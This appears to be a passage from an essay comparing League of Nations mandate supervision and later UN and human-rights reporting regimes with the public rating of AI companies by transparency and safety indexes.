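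Casualty estimates also differ. The Massachusetts Historical Society says that several hundred people died, including women and children, and that the exact number is still disputed. The 1977 article gives about 5,000 Arabs killed or wounded, 500 neutrals killed or wounded and 137 French dead, along with nearly $9 million in property damage. The larger figures include the wounded, so the two estimates may be closer than they look.

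The French foreign ministry described a slow bombardment of the quarters where insurgents had gathered and called the measures "most moderate", according to the press report *A Different Version*. Sarrail told a parliamentary commission in Paris that a few shells had ended the revolt, according to the press report *Syrian Mandate*. In fact, fighting continued well into 1926.

### Why France recalled Sarrail

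France replaced Sarrail within weeks, and the order of events suggests that the pressure came from Paris rather than from international oversight. By 29 October several French newspapers had turned against him. According to *Ordeal of Damascus*, *Le Matin* complained that his reports discussed the weather and the cost of living and gave two lines to the gravest events. *L'Écho de Paris* said that France's president had asked the prime minister, Paul Painlevé, to restore calm at any cost.

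Newspapers were soon demanding Sarrail's recall. *Tragedy of Damascus* reports that the United States protested because nobody had warned American residents in the city. The cabinet summoned Sarrail to Paris, and observers expected a civilian to replace him. TIME's *Syrian Scandal* reported that the Mandates Commission had at that point only asked France for "official comment" on the petitions and protests it had received. Henry de Jouvenel, a senator and journalist, became high commissioner in November, three months before the Commission considered the crisis in detail.

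Sarrail's French critics accused him of incompetence and of failing to keep his own government informed, and the Commission might not have raised the same objections. Some of the hostility was partisan, because he had powerful friends on the French left. The mandate may still have added to the pressure, since some people hinted that the League would take Syria away from France. To establish that the League contributed to the recall, a historian would need cabinet papers showing that ministers worried about it.

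### The special session in Rome

The Commission met in Rome in February 1926. France supplied a detailed memorandum, and a committee of Syrian and Palestinian Arabs petitioned for France to give up the mandate, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, a news service. Robert de Caix, who had shaped French strategy in Syria, answered the members' questions.

The Commission's report came out in March with France's comments. The Commission criticised the turnover of high commissioners, five in six years, and blamed the revolt partly on the heavy-handed rule of an earlier governor. It said that Sarrail had treated a delegation of Druze leaders abruptly and shown little sympathy for the population, and that tying Syria's currency to the French franc had hurt the economy. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Report of Permanent Mandates Commission on Syrian Situation Published* (1926) lists these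 criticisms, which concern the causes of the revolt more than the shelling of Damascus. The Commission then expressed confidence in de Jouvenel and noted France's promise to help Syrians towards self-government. This made the criticism easy for France to accept, because most of it was directed at officials who had already left.

Sir Austen Chamberlain, the British foreign secretary, proposed that the League Council postpone its reply to the petition until a later meeting, and the Council agreed, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *League Council Postpones Reply to Petition of Syrio-palestine Congress* (1926). In Pedersen's account, Chamberlain and his French counterpart, Aristide Briand, worked together to contain the crisis and keep Lugard's criticisms quiet. Britain held mandates next door in Iraq and Palestine, so it had little reason to want a precedent for revoking one.

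De Jouvenel later appeared before the Commission himself, and the members were less polite than they had been in Rome. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that they accused him of demanding unconditional surrender when the Council had wanted negotiations, and of censoring the Rome report inside Syria. They also raised a second bombardment of Damascus, in May 1926. The censorship shows that France could tolerate criticism in European newspapers but did not want Syrians to read it.

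The Commission upheld French rule once France had promised to cooperate. Less than a year after the shelling, France had crushed the revolt, and its international position in Syria was secure enough to last into the Second World War. Oversight had brought a good deal of disclosure through a special report, a cross-examination and a personal appearance by the high commissioner, but the second bombardment makes it hard to argue that oversight restrained the army.

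### Germany and the rules

Germany joined the League in September 1926, and everyone knew it wanted its former colonies back. Pedersen explains in the interview with Shenk that the German foreign ministry thought this unrealistic and decided that if Germany could not have the territories, nobody else should profit from them either. It therefore insisted that the governing powers were not sovereign, that businesses from every League state should have equal access, and that the territories should become independent as soon as possible.

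German officials admitted privately that they would have argued differently if Germany had still owned colonies, but their arguments were no less useful to the Commission. Humanitarian groups could write petitions, but Germany could speak in the Council, follow the Commission's work through its diplomats, and threaten to go to the international court, as it did over Britain's plans for Tanganyika. The governing powers also had to take Germany seriously because they wanted its cooperation in Europe.

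A rival could also provoke retaliation. According to The Nation, the appointment of a German to the Commission outraged France, which made sure that German businesses never benefited from the free-trade rules in its West African mandates. Britain, under the same rules, let Germans benefit in its part of Cameroon, so German pressure was evidently not enough when a governing power was determined to resist.

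Germany's interests also limited how much its presence could help the inhabitants. It cared about ownership and trade, the subjects on which the Commission had most success. Its membership did not get the Samoan petitioners a fair hearing when the Commission condemned them in 1928.

The years after Germany announced its departure in 1933 give some idea of how much a rival had mattered. Until 1934, Pedersen told the Toynbee Prize Foundation, the full Assembly discussed the Commission's reports, which brought press coverage and debate. After that only the Council reviewed them, and she describes the system as running "on autopilot". Some disputes were still too big to escape publicity, such as Britain's handling of the Arab revolt in Palestine. The League was also losing authority for other reasons, including Italy's attack on Ethiopia, so Germany's departure does not explain the whole decline.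 But when the Assembly debates stopped, the Commission lost much of its audience, even though its powers had not changed.

### Whether the League weakened the empires

Historians broadly agree that the mandates system did little to make colonial rule more humane, but they disagree about whether it had other, more important effects.

Pedersen argues that the mandates system led the empires to lose their legitimacy during the League years, although they accepted this only after a world war and many later struggles. The system led much of the Western public to accept the peace settlement, but most people under mandate never did, particularly in the Middle East. Nationalists learned to address the League as well as their rulers. Pedersen cites Syria, South West Africa and Palestine as places where military victories turned into diplomatic defeats.

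The two crises fit the first half of this argument better than the second. South Africa and France had to defend themselves in public, and The Nation traces South Africa's later isolation back to the Bondelswarts affair. But South Africa kept its territory for decades, and France kept its own until the Second World War. The League also helped France by approving its continued rule after the revolt.

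The legal scholar Antony Anghie focuses more on what the empires kept. Pedersen, who acknowledges her debt to him, says the League helped create a damaged kind of sovereignty, in which former colonies could become states in law while foreign powers and companies kept control of much of their economic life. The League's rules on free trade and equal access for foreign business made this easier, because new states took on those obligations at independence. Iraq, where Britain kept its airfields and its hold on the oil industry, is the clearest example.

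The two views are compatible, because an empire can lose the argument for ruling a country directly and still find a cheaper way to profit from it. But they suggest different verdicts on the oversight. In Pedersen's account, the publicity had consequences that its designers never intended and would not have wanted. In Anghie's, the powerful states got much of what they had originally wanted from the territories.

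Greenberg, in *A World Made Safe for Empire*, doubts that the arguments in Geneva mattered as much as Pedersen's attention to them implies. The Commission could only shame governments and hope their voters would object, which he calls a flimsy mechanism at best. Colonial officials learned what to say in Geneva and mostly carried on as before. But he grants that Belgium eventually sent some food to famine victims in Rwanda, and that Britain had to change its plans for Iraq to win international approval. He also thinks governments valued the Commission because its approval gave them standing with other European powers, which would explain why they sent senior politicians to answer questions from a body that could not punish them.

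The case of the Bondelswarts makes Greenberg's doubts hard to dismiss. The Commission found that South Africa had been excessively severe in killing people, and the League published the finding, but the Bondelswarts remained poor. The Nation's reviewer accepts that the Commission helped isolate South Africa but concludes that fundamental change there came only from internal struggles.

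## Statistical studies of reporting, ratings and public naming

The League supervised fifteen mandates, each with its own causes of revolt, reform or neglect, so historians who disagree about its influence have few cases to compare. Political scientists have since studied similar forms of oversight across most of the world's states. Researchers have also audited and graded a much smaller number of technology companies.

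Overseers rarely choose their targets at random, so a larger sample does not by itself show whether oversight caused a change in behaviour. A government that reports conscientiously may already be improving, which makes reporting look more effective than it is. But campaigners tend to name governments whose abuses are getting worse, which can make publicity look useless or even harmful.

### Reports to the Committee Against Torture

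The UN Convention Against Torture, in force since 1987, has a procedure similar to the Mandates Commission's. Governments report every few years, and independent experts question their delegates in public and publish observations that they cannot enforce.

Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, collected data on states' reports to the committee and compared them with how widespread torture was. They concluded that the reporting process had reduced torture and inhumane treatment. They argue that it works mainly through domestic politics, because the review gives campaigners, journalists and legislators information they can use against their own government. Some negotiators had intended this. In the early 1980s some states wanted a committee with extensive powers, on the grounds that "self-policing by states has not been entirely successful", but others resisted.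 Creamer and Simmons found that self-reporting came up in these discussions as a way to strengthen accountability within each country.

In *The Proof Is in the Process*, a companion article covering several treaties, Creamer and Simmons (2019) documented four ways reporting can help: officials absorb the norms they have to report on, governments learn how to meet them, people at home mobilise, and the law develops.

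The main weakness is that states choose how seriously to take their reports. A government that has decided to stop torture will probably also report on time, and statistical controls can only partly separate the effect of reporting from the effect of that decision. Torture is also hard to measure because it happens in secret, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its exact size.

The finding probably overstates how much reporting to the League achieved. Reporting helps most where the people affected can put pressure on their government. New Zealand's voters could read the Commission's minutes, but the Samoans living under New Zealand's administrator could not vote for the parliament in Wellington. AI developers have no voters, but their staff, customers and legislators can use what they disclose.

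### Grades for action against human trafficking

Since 2001 the US State Department has published an annual report that sorts countries into tiers by what their governments do about human trafficking. It later added a watch list for countries close to the bottom tier. Kelley and Simmons (2015), in *Politics by number*, found that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime if the report covered them, and also if they were on the watch list.

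A new criminal law is a change of policy, the third of the four grades of constraint, so this is better evidence that ratings change behaviour than anything in the League's record. But in the early years the State Department covered only countries where it had found a significant number of victims, and those countries had other reasons to legislate.

A new law also does not mean less trafficking. The Heritage Foundation's *How to Assess Human Trafficking in Asia* explains that the State Department looks at prosecutions, convictions and help for victims, not studies of how common trafficking is. A government can therefore earn a better grade while the number of victims stays the same. A critique published by openDemocracy argues that American alliances sometimes influence anti-trafficking efforts more than need does.

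The ratings also carry a threat, because American law allows the government to withhold some kinds of aid from countries in the lowest tier. Kelley and Simmons emphasise social pressure, and they may be right that embarrassment explains much of the effect. But they studied ratings published by a superpower that could also withdraw aid, and the Mandates Commission had no comparable power.

### Naming governments that abuse human rights

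Publicity without a grade or a regular report has a less encouraging record. In *Sticks and Stones*, Hafner-Burton (2008) compared the conduct of governments in 145 countries from 1975 to 2000, before and after campaign groups, the news media and international organisations publicised their abuses. Governments often improved political rights afterwards, but political killings, torture and similar abuses continued or increased.

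She offers two explanations. Governments can change some practices more easily than others, since a president can call an election but may not control the police. Some governments also use repression to offset the concessions they make. France bombarded Damascus a second time after promising progress towards self-government, which would fit the second explanation.

The selection problem is serious because some of the abuses would have continued whatever anyone published. The study is therefore good evidence that publicity often fails to stop violence, but weaker evidence that it makes violence worse.

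Amanda Murdie and David Davis studied when naming works, using data on the activities of more than 400 human rights organisations. *Shaming and blaming*, their summary for general readers on OpenGlobalRights, reports that naming alone did not improve governments' conduct, but that it helped when the organisations also worked inside the country or when other governments and institutions joined in. Their data came from Reuters news reports, so they would have missed campaigns that Reuters did not cover. OpenGlobalRights later published a defence of the method, *Shaming campaigns as a human rights tool*, which calls it necessary and effective, with a caveat.

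Others remain sceptical of shaming. Kinzelbach and Lehmann (2015) reviewed the research in *Can Shaming Promote Human Rights* and warned that a government may concede one right and then clamp down on others. Snyder (2019) thinks social science offers "at best tenuous support" for an agenda based on shaming.

Who does the naming may also matter. According to an essay in Public Seminar, criticism by other states often provokes defiance. When Senator Ted Cruz proposed in 2014 to rename the street outside China's embassy in Washington after a Chinese dissident, some people in China suggested renaming the American embassy's street after Edward Snowden. A government can dismiss a hostile critic more easily, as France did when Germany criticised the French mandates, though German pressure probably helped to defeat the plan for Tanganyika.

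### Mandates and ordinary colonies

None of these studies compares mandates with unsupervised colonies, which would be the most direct statistical test of League supervision. Ralph Bunche's dissertation compared French Togo with neighbouring Dahomey, an ordinary French colony, but one pair of territories is too few for a statistical conclusion. Economists have since used the borders that divided Togoland and Cameroon to compare British with French rule, but both sides of those borders were mandates, so the comparisons provide little evidence about the effect of supervision.

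A better design would follow several pairs of neighbouring territories under the same empire, such as Tanganyika and Kenya, from before 1920 into the 1930s. It would need outcomes that colonial governments recorded the same way in both places, perhaps school enrolment or health spending. Even then there would be few pairs, and Kenya had many more white settlers than Tanganyika.

### The audit of facial analysis software

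The best-known study of naming companies concerns software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. All three products, now long out of date, were far less accurate for women with darker skin than for anyone else.

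Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, two companies that the first audit had not named.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Overall error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
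| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, and they then performed much better than the two companies that had not been named. The timing makes it likely that the audit sped up these releases, and Raji and Buolamwini treat the result as evidence that public disclosure works. The companies remedied a specific fault, which is the second grade of constraint.

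But the table has no starting error rates for Amazon and Kairos, which were not tested at the start, so they may have improved just as fast from a worse position. The named companies could also have already been better at this kind of work, and five companies are too few for such differences to average out. Error fell most for the group the audit had singled out, but this may only reflect that the group had the most room for improvement, since error for lighter-skinned men was already below 1 per cent.

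The second test also used the same photographs as the first, and the companies knew what kind of images they had failed on. A product can do well on official portraits of politicians and still make mistakes on a blurred picture from a security camera. Naming did not always bring a quick admission either. Amazon disputed the method when the second audit named it in January 2019.

The fault was fairly easy to fix, and customers had no reason to prefer the less accurate product. The result is therefore more relevant to a repair like OpenAI's fix to ChatGPT Agent than to a decision to delay a profitable model.

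### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have rated AI developers' openness since October 2023. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index uses 100 one-point indicators to score what a company discloses about how it built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. The first edition scored ten companies on public information, and they averaged 37 points.

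For the second edition, in May 2024, the researchers asked companies to submit reports. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that fourteen did, and that the average score rose to 58, with gains in all three areas the index covers. The companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some of it was easy to disclose, such as the fact that a company did not pay people to create training data, but several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used. The index almost certainly caused these disclosures, because the companies made them in reports that the researchers had requested.

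*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies, and the average fell back to 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Among companies also rated in 2024, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. The researchers had rewritten the indicators and added companies, so the averages are not directly comparable. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its model's energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although its score was still far above its 2023 level.

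The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 to 30 per cent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The companies that declined suffered no obvious penalty beyond a lower score. By contrast, most governing powers, which were bound by treaty, kept reporting to the Mandates Commission.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid the bottom but see little benefit in being near the top. If so, a ranking can push the worst performers towards the average but has little effect once they get there. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, rather than on industry-wide incentives.

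### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades companies on safety more broadly. In its first index, published in late 2024, Anthropic got a C and five other companies got a D+ or worse. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said in an interview at the time that the purpose was "not to shame anybody", according to the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The institute now says openly that it wants to create "reputational pressure".

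For the fourth edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), Future of Life Institute staff gathered evidence on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. They drew on public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

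| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |

The top scores have barely changed in a year. OpenAI's overall grade dropped from C+ to C in the 2026 scorecard because of a difference of 0.03, and the report's text still lists it as a C+. Changes this small are meaningless because the panel and the indicators also changed between editions.

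Even large changes in a score can be hard to interpret. DeepSeek's score almost tripled in December 2025 and then fell by more than half, although the company had no published safety framework in either edition. In December the reviewers gave Chinese companies credit for practices that Chinese law requires, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). DeepSeek's score probably changed more because of how the panel judged the company than because of anything the company did.

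Companies have responded to the index mostly by disclosing more information. Anthropic and Google DeepMind answered the survey for the December 2025 edition, and both disclosed details of how staff could raise concerns. The institute told Meta it should answer too, and Meta did so in 2026, but xAI stopped answering that year.

The most substantial change concerns whistleblowing. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit, began campaigning for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Its appeal, *Call on AI Companies*, cited the index's finding that most had not. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) records that Anthropic then told the institute it planned to publish more. In December Anthropic published its policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework. The policy forbids retaliation and commits the company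 to internal and external reviews of how well it follows the policy.

AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) credits Anthropic with being the first company to publish its whistleblowing policy without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. That is a little generous, because a Californian law giving whistleblowers new protections was about to take effect on 1 January. Anthropic had supported the law, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, so it may have wanted to publish anyway. The campaign and the index probably affected the timing. They had less effect on other companies. One, which AIWI did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter, and by June 2026 only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a policy.

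### Raising a score without improving safety

The institute's website lists ways for companies to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort". Some would make models safer, but others would only change what the company says or signs.

Half of the ten indicators on information sharing concern voluntary cooperation. A company gains marks for signing the Seoul commitments or the EU's code of practice, reporting to a G7 scheme, and answering the institute's own survey. It also gains marks for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The institute organised that statement, so a company's grade depends slightly on whether it agrees with the institute. Four of the nine companies had no safety framework in 2026, but the reviewers gave some of them a little credit in that area for having signed commitments.

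Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth shows how an overall score can hide a decline in one area. Its biggest gain was in information sharing, where it went from D- to D+ in the edition for which it first answered the survey. It had also improved its framework and done more testing. But its grade for current harms, the area closest to how products behave in practice, fell from D+ to D-. New indicators on incidents and military use may explain part of that fall.

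Companies also supply much of the evidence. The institute says it cannot verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, as the Mandates Commission did with New Zealand's accounts. A company can train a model to do well on a published safety benchmark without making it behave well elsewhere. A company can also earn points on a transparency index by admitting that it took no precautions. In 2024 some developers missed points on safeguards because they had never stated that their model had none.

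Grades can rise while a company weakens its promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-. The panel liked the new version's greater detail and provision for outside reviews, and an average can hide the loss of the promise that would have restricted the company most.

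Some real improvements do not raise a company's grade. The institute does not grade how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because they disclose too little about it. A company with a limited safety budget would therefore get a better grade by publishing another policy than by spending the money on protecting its weights.

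## Refusal and exit by colonial powers

Refusing to report was more serious for a colonial power than for a company, because it broke a treaty. Some governments refused anyway, and others found a permitted way to avoid reporting. The longest dispute concerned South West Africa, where South Africa stopped reporting in 1949 and remained in the territory until 1990.

### South Africa's refusal of trusteeship

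When the League dissolved itself in April 1946, the governing powers said they would keep to the terms of their mandates until they had made new arrangements with the UN. The General Assembly had already invited them to put their territories under trusteeship. The International Court of Justice (1971), the UN's court for disputes between states, later recorded that every governing power except South Africa either put its territory under trusteeship or offered it independence.

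South Africa asked the General Assembly to let it annex South West Africa. The Assembly refused in December 1946, and South Africa dropped the plan within a year. This is probably the best evidence that UN supervision constrained South Africa. But the concession was mostly formal, because the mandate had always allowed South Africa to apply its own laws in the territory, and in 1949 South Africa gave the territory's white voters seats in its own parliament.

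The Trusteeship Council criticised the one report that South Africa sent the UN, which covered 1946. The National Party, which introduced apartheid, came to power in 1948. On 11 July 1949 its government wrote that it no longer saw any "real benefit" in reporting and would stop "in the interests of efficient administration". The General Assembly expressed regret and asked it to resume reporting, but could not penalise it.

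### The advisory opinions of the 1950s

The Assembly then asked the Court what South Africa's legal position was. The International Court of Justice (1950) answered exactly a year after the letter. The judges found unanimously that the territory was still under mandate and that South Africa could not change its status alone. By twelve votes to two, they found that South Africa still had to send reports and petitions, now to the UN. But by eight votes to six, they found no duty to place the territory under trusteeship. The Court also limited UN supervision to the degree the League had exercised.

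A UN committee offered South Africa a close copy of the old mandate arrangement, including a new version of the Mandates Commission. South Africa rejected any supervision by the UN, and talks continued without result until 1959. South Africa could ignore the Court because advisory opinions are not binding.

The next two opinions dealt with how the UN could supervise a government that would not take part. The Assembly wanted to decide such questions by a two-thirds majority. The League Council had needed unanimity, which gave a governing power on the Council a veto. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice about the change, and the judges unanimously accepted the two-thirds rule in *Voting Procedure on Questions Relating to Reports and Petitions* (1955).

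In December 1955 the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether its committee could hear petitioners in person. In June 1956 the Court found by eight votes to five that the League Council could have allowed hearings, though the League had never granted one. The Court's *Admissibility of Hearings of Petitioners by the Committee on South-West Africa* (1956) explains that hearings might help a committee that had to work without the governing power's assistance. By refusing to assist the committee, South Africa had thus lost a protection against hearings that the governing powers had won in Geneva in 1927. It still controlled the territory, but it could no longer control who described it to the UN. The Assembly had already heard Michael Scott, an Anglican priest who spoke for African inhabitants, according to papers that the UN sent to the Court.

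### The failed case of 1966

Ethiopia and Liberia sued South Africa in November 1960, seeking a binding judgment. They alleged that it had failed to promote the inhabitants' welfare, built military bases and stopped reporting. Both were former League members, and the mandate allowed League members to take disputes about it to the international court. The court accepted the case in 1962 by eight votes to seven.

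On 18 July 1966 the International Court of Justice rejected Ethiopia and Liberia's case against South Africa over its mandate for South West Africa. The judges split seven to seven, and the president, Sir Percy Spender of Australia, decided the case with his casting vote. According to the Court's *Summary of the Judgment of 18 July 1966* (1966), a League member could sue over its own special interests in a territory, but only the League itself could hold a governing power to its duties towards the inhabitants. Ethiopia and Liberia therefore had no right to a ruling, and the Court did not decide whether the mandate was still in force or whether South Africa had broken it.

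The two countries had argued that a governing power could otherwise flout its mandate at will. The majority replied that obligations nobody could enforce had always been "the rule rather than the exception" in international affairs. This described the League fairly, but the majority's position left the inhabitants with a right that no one could claim for them.

Chance played a large part in the result. A digest by the American lawyer Bishop shows that six of the seven judges in the 1966 majority had also voted against hearing the case in 1962. Changes on the bench had since removed their opponents' advantage. The International Commission of Jurists' *South West Africa* (1966) noted criticism of the judgment from around the world.

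South Africa's victory soon made its position worse. In October 1966 the General Assembly ended the mandate and declared that South Africa had no other right to govern the territory. The South West Africa People's Organisation (SWAPO), the main independence movement, had already fought its first battle with South African forces in August. SWAPO said the judgment had left it no choice but to fight, but it had been training guerrillas for several years, so the judgment at most affected when the fighting began.

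### What the 1971 opinion added

The Security Council declared South Africa's presence illegal in 1970 and asked the Court what the legal consequences were. South Africa claimed a right to stay based on conquest, long occupation and the wishes of the inhabitants, and its representative said no law prevented it from annexing the territory. South Africa also offered to hold a plebiscite that it and the Court would supervise jointly. The judges declined because they had already found its presence illegal and needed no further evidence. They also repeated a point from 1950, that South Africa could not keep its rights under the mandate while rejecting its duties.

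In *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), the International Court of Justice told South Africa, by thirteen votes to two, to leave Namibia, as the UN now called the territory, immediately. By eleven votes to four, it told other UN members not to recognise or support South African rule there. They were not to make treaties with South Africa on Namibia's behalf, keep consuls there, or enter economic dealings that would strengthen South Africa's hold. They could still accept South African records of births, deaths and marriages, so that ordinary people did not suffer. The Court acknowledged that the General Assembly lacked the power to make South Africa leave.

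South Africa rejected the International Court of Justice's 1971 advisory opinion and stayed in Namibia for another nineteen years. But the opinion went further than publicity could, because it set out what other governments were obliged to do. Their response was uneven. The United States had begun to discourage investment in Namibia in 1970, but Britain later bought uranium from a large mine there.

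The opinion also encouraged people inside Namibia. Within days, the leaders of its two main black Lutheran churches sent South Africa's prime minister an open letter supporting the opinion, and pastors read the letter to their congregations. That December, thousands of contract workers went on strike. They were protesting mainly against the labour system, though the opinion may have raised their confidence.

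### War, sanctions and the settlement of 1988

Angola's independence in 1975 gave SWAPO bases across the border. South African forces fought SWAPO, the Angolan army and Cuban troops there. Meanwhile, five Western governments negotiated a plan for a ceasefire and UN-supervised elections, and the Security Council adopted the plan in 1978. South Africa accepted it in principle, then delayed it for ten years.

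South Africa's Western partners made it easier to delay Namibia's independence. In 1981 the United States, Britain and France vetoed broad economic sanctions over Namibia, and the United States tied the territory's independence to Cuba's withdrawal from Angola. Pressure rose sharply after 1985, when foreign banks refused to renew loans to South Africa. The US Congress imposed sanctions the next year. The banks and Congress were reacting mainly to repression inside South Africa itself. In 1987 and 1988 the fighting in Angola became much heavier, and Cuban troops advanced towards the Namibian border.

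In December 1988 South Africa agreed to carry out the UN plan, and Cuba agreed to leave Angola. SWAPO won the election of November 1989, and Namibia became independent on 21 March 1990.

War, money and the end of the Cold War explain why South Africa left Namibia when it did. Four decades of legal argument influenced the terms of its departure more than the timing. No government recognised the local administrations that South Africa set up in Namibia, so South Africa could not end the dispute by handing power to its own allies. The mandate was not the only reason for this, because other governments also refused to recognise the "homelands" that South Africa declared independent within its own borders, where no mandate applied.

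### Iraq's release in 1932

Britain left Iraq with the League's approval. A treaty of June 1930 committed Britain to sponsor Iraq's membership of the League and let Britain keep its air bases there. In September 1931 the League Council asked the Mandates Commission whether Iraq was ready. The Commission had already proposed five conditions for ending any mandate: a settled government, the ability to defend the country, public order, adequate finances and fair courts.

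In the report on Iraq in the League of Nations' *Minutes of the Twenty-First Session* (1931), the members stated that they had had no opportunity to observe conditions there at first hand. They relied on Britain's reports, its representatives' answers, and petitions with Britain's comments attached. Having no information to the contrary, they accepted that Iraq had a working government and could keep order. Iraq's army could not defend the country against a foreign attack, so they counted the alliance with Britain and future League membership as its defence. The alliance treaty therefore helped Iraq qualify for independence, although it also made outsiders doubt that Iraq would be independent.

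Britain had told the Commission that it would bear the "moral responsibility" if Iraq proved unworthy of confidence. The Commission wrote that it could not have considered ending the mandate without this promise. It found parts of the treaty "somewhat unusual" but concluded that the treaty did not explicitly infringe Iraq's independence. In her interview with Shenk, Pedersen says that the Commission was very reluctant to agree, because British-dominated companies would still control the oil and the British air force would still control the airfields. France and Italy agreed once they had secured their own shares of the oil. Iraqi leaders helped Britain win approval because no better form of independence was on offer.

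The Commission had one clear warning in the case of the Bahais, a religious minority whose property in Baghdad the Iraqi courts had awarded to others. The League Council asked Britain in 1929 to remedy the injustice, but the League of Nations minutes show that nothing had changed by November 1931. Sir Francis Humphrys, Britain's high commissioner, said there had been over a hundred consultations, but parliament would not overturn the ruling of Iraq's highest court. The Belgian member, Pierre Orts, concluded that Iraq's government was too weak to make a majority respect a minority's rights.

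The Commission responded by asking for guarantees. Iraq had to promise to protect minorities, who could petition the League, and to accept the international court's rulings on disputes over that promise. It also had to give League members equal treatment in trade for a time. Iraq joined the League in October 1932. In August 1933 its army killed hundreds of Assyrians, members of a Christian minority, at Simele and in nearby villages. The League looked for somewhere to resettle the survivors. Britain faced no penalty for having vouched for Iraq, because the guarantees bound only the new state.

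Britain had kept enough control in Iraq to return. After a coup brought a hostile government to power in Baghdad in 1941, Britain used one of its air bases in a campaign to overthrow that government.

### Japan's islands and Nauru's phosphate

Japan announced in March 1933 that it would leave the League, after the Assembly condemned its occupation of Manchuria. It kept its Pacific mandate, arguing that the Allied powers, not the League, had given it the islands. The other members did not press for a decision. Japan went on sending annual reports until 1938, three years after its departure took effect, probably because they took little effort and supported its claim to be governing the islands lawfully.

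The mandate banned fortifications. When Commission members asked about costly harbour works, Japan replied that the works were for trade, and nobody from Geneva could go and check. Historians disagree about when Japan began to prepare the islands for war, but large-scale military building was under way by 1940. Japan's continued reporting was therefore poor evidence that it was still complying with the mandate.

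Nauru's dispute was about money. Australia governed the island for itself, Britain and New Zealand, and a body owned by the three governments mined the island's phosphate and sold it cheaply to their farmers. In 1967 Nauru's head chief, Hammer DeRoburt, sent the Trusteeship Council three petitions about stalled negotiations over the phosphate. According to the United Nations digest, he withdrew them once the talks had taken place. The petitions may have helped to restart the talks, but the Council never had to take a position. The three governments agreed to sell the industry to the Nauruans, and Nauru became independent on 31 January 1968.

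Nauru and the three governments disagreed over who should restore the land that mining had ruined. DeRoburt told the Trusteeship Council that the governments were responsible for all land mined before July 1967. Nauru sued Australia in the International Court of Justice in 1989. Australia argued that the UN had closed the matter when it ended the trusteeship, but in 1992 the judges disagreed and allowed most of the case to go ahead. The next year Australia settled for 107 million Australian dollars, paid partly in instalments over twenty years, and Britain and New Zealand each contributed 12 million. The Court never ruled on who was to blame, but the prospect of a binding judgment had secured compensation that the Trusteeship Council could not.

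### The American strategic trust

The United States took over Japan's mandated islands in the Pacific after the Second World War. It had no need to refuse supervision because it had helped to design a mild form of it. The islands were designated "strategic", which put them under the Security Council, where the United States had a veto. Article 83 of the UN Charter still let the Trusteeship Council examine social, economic and political conditions on the Security Council's behalf, but security considerations came first.

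The United Nations' *Article 83* covers most of the 1970s, when the Trusteeship Council sent the Security Council a report every year and the Security Council acted on none of them. The Trusteeship Council received 53 written petitions and heard 50 speakers. Many of them raised war damage, military use of land or the resettlement of Bikini and Enewetok, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons. The Trusteeship Council took note of the petitions in batches and passed no resolution on the substance of any of them, although it had debated the Marshall Islanders' petition of 1954 separately.

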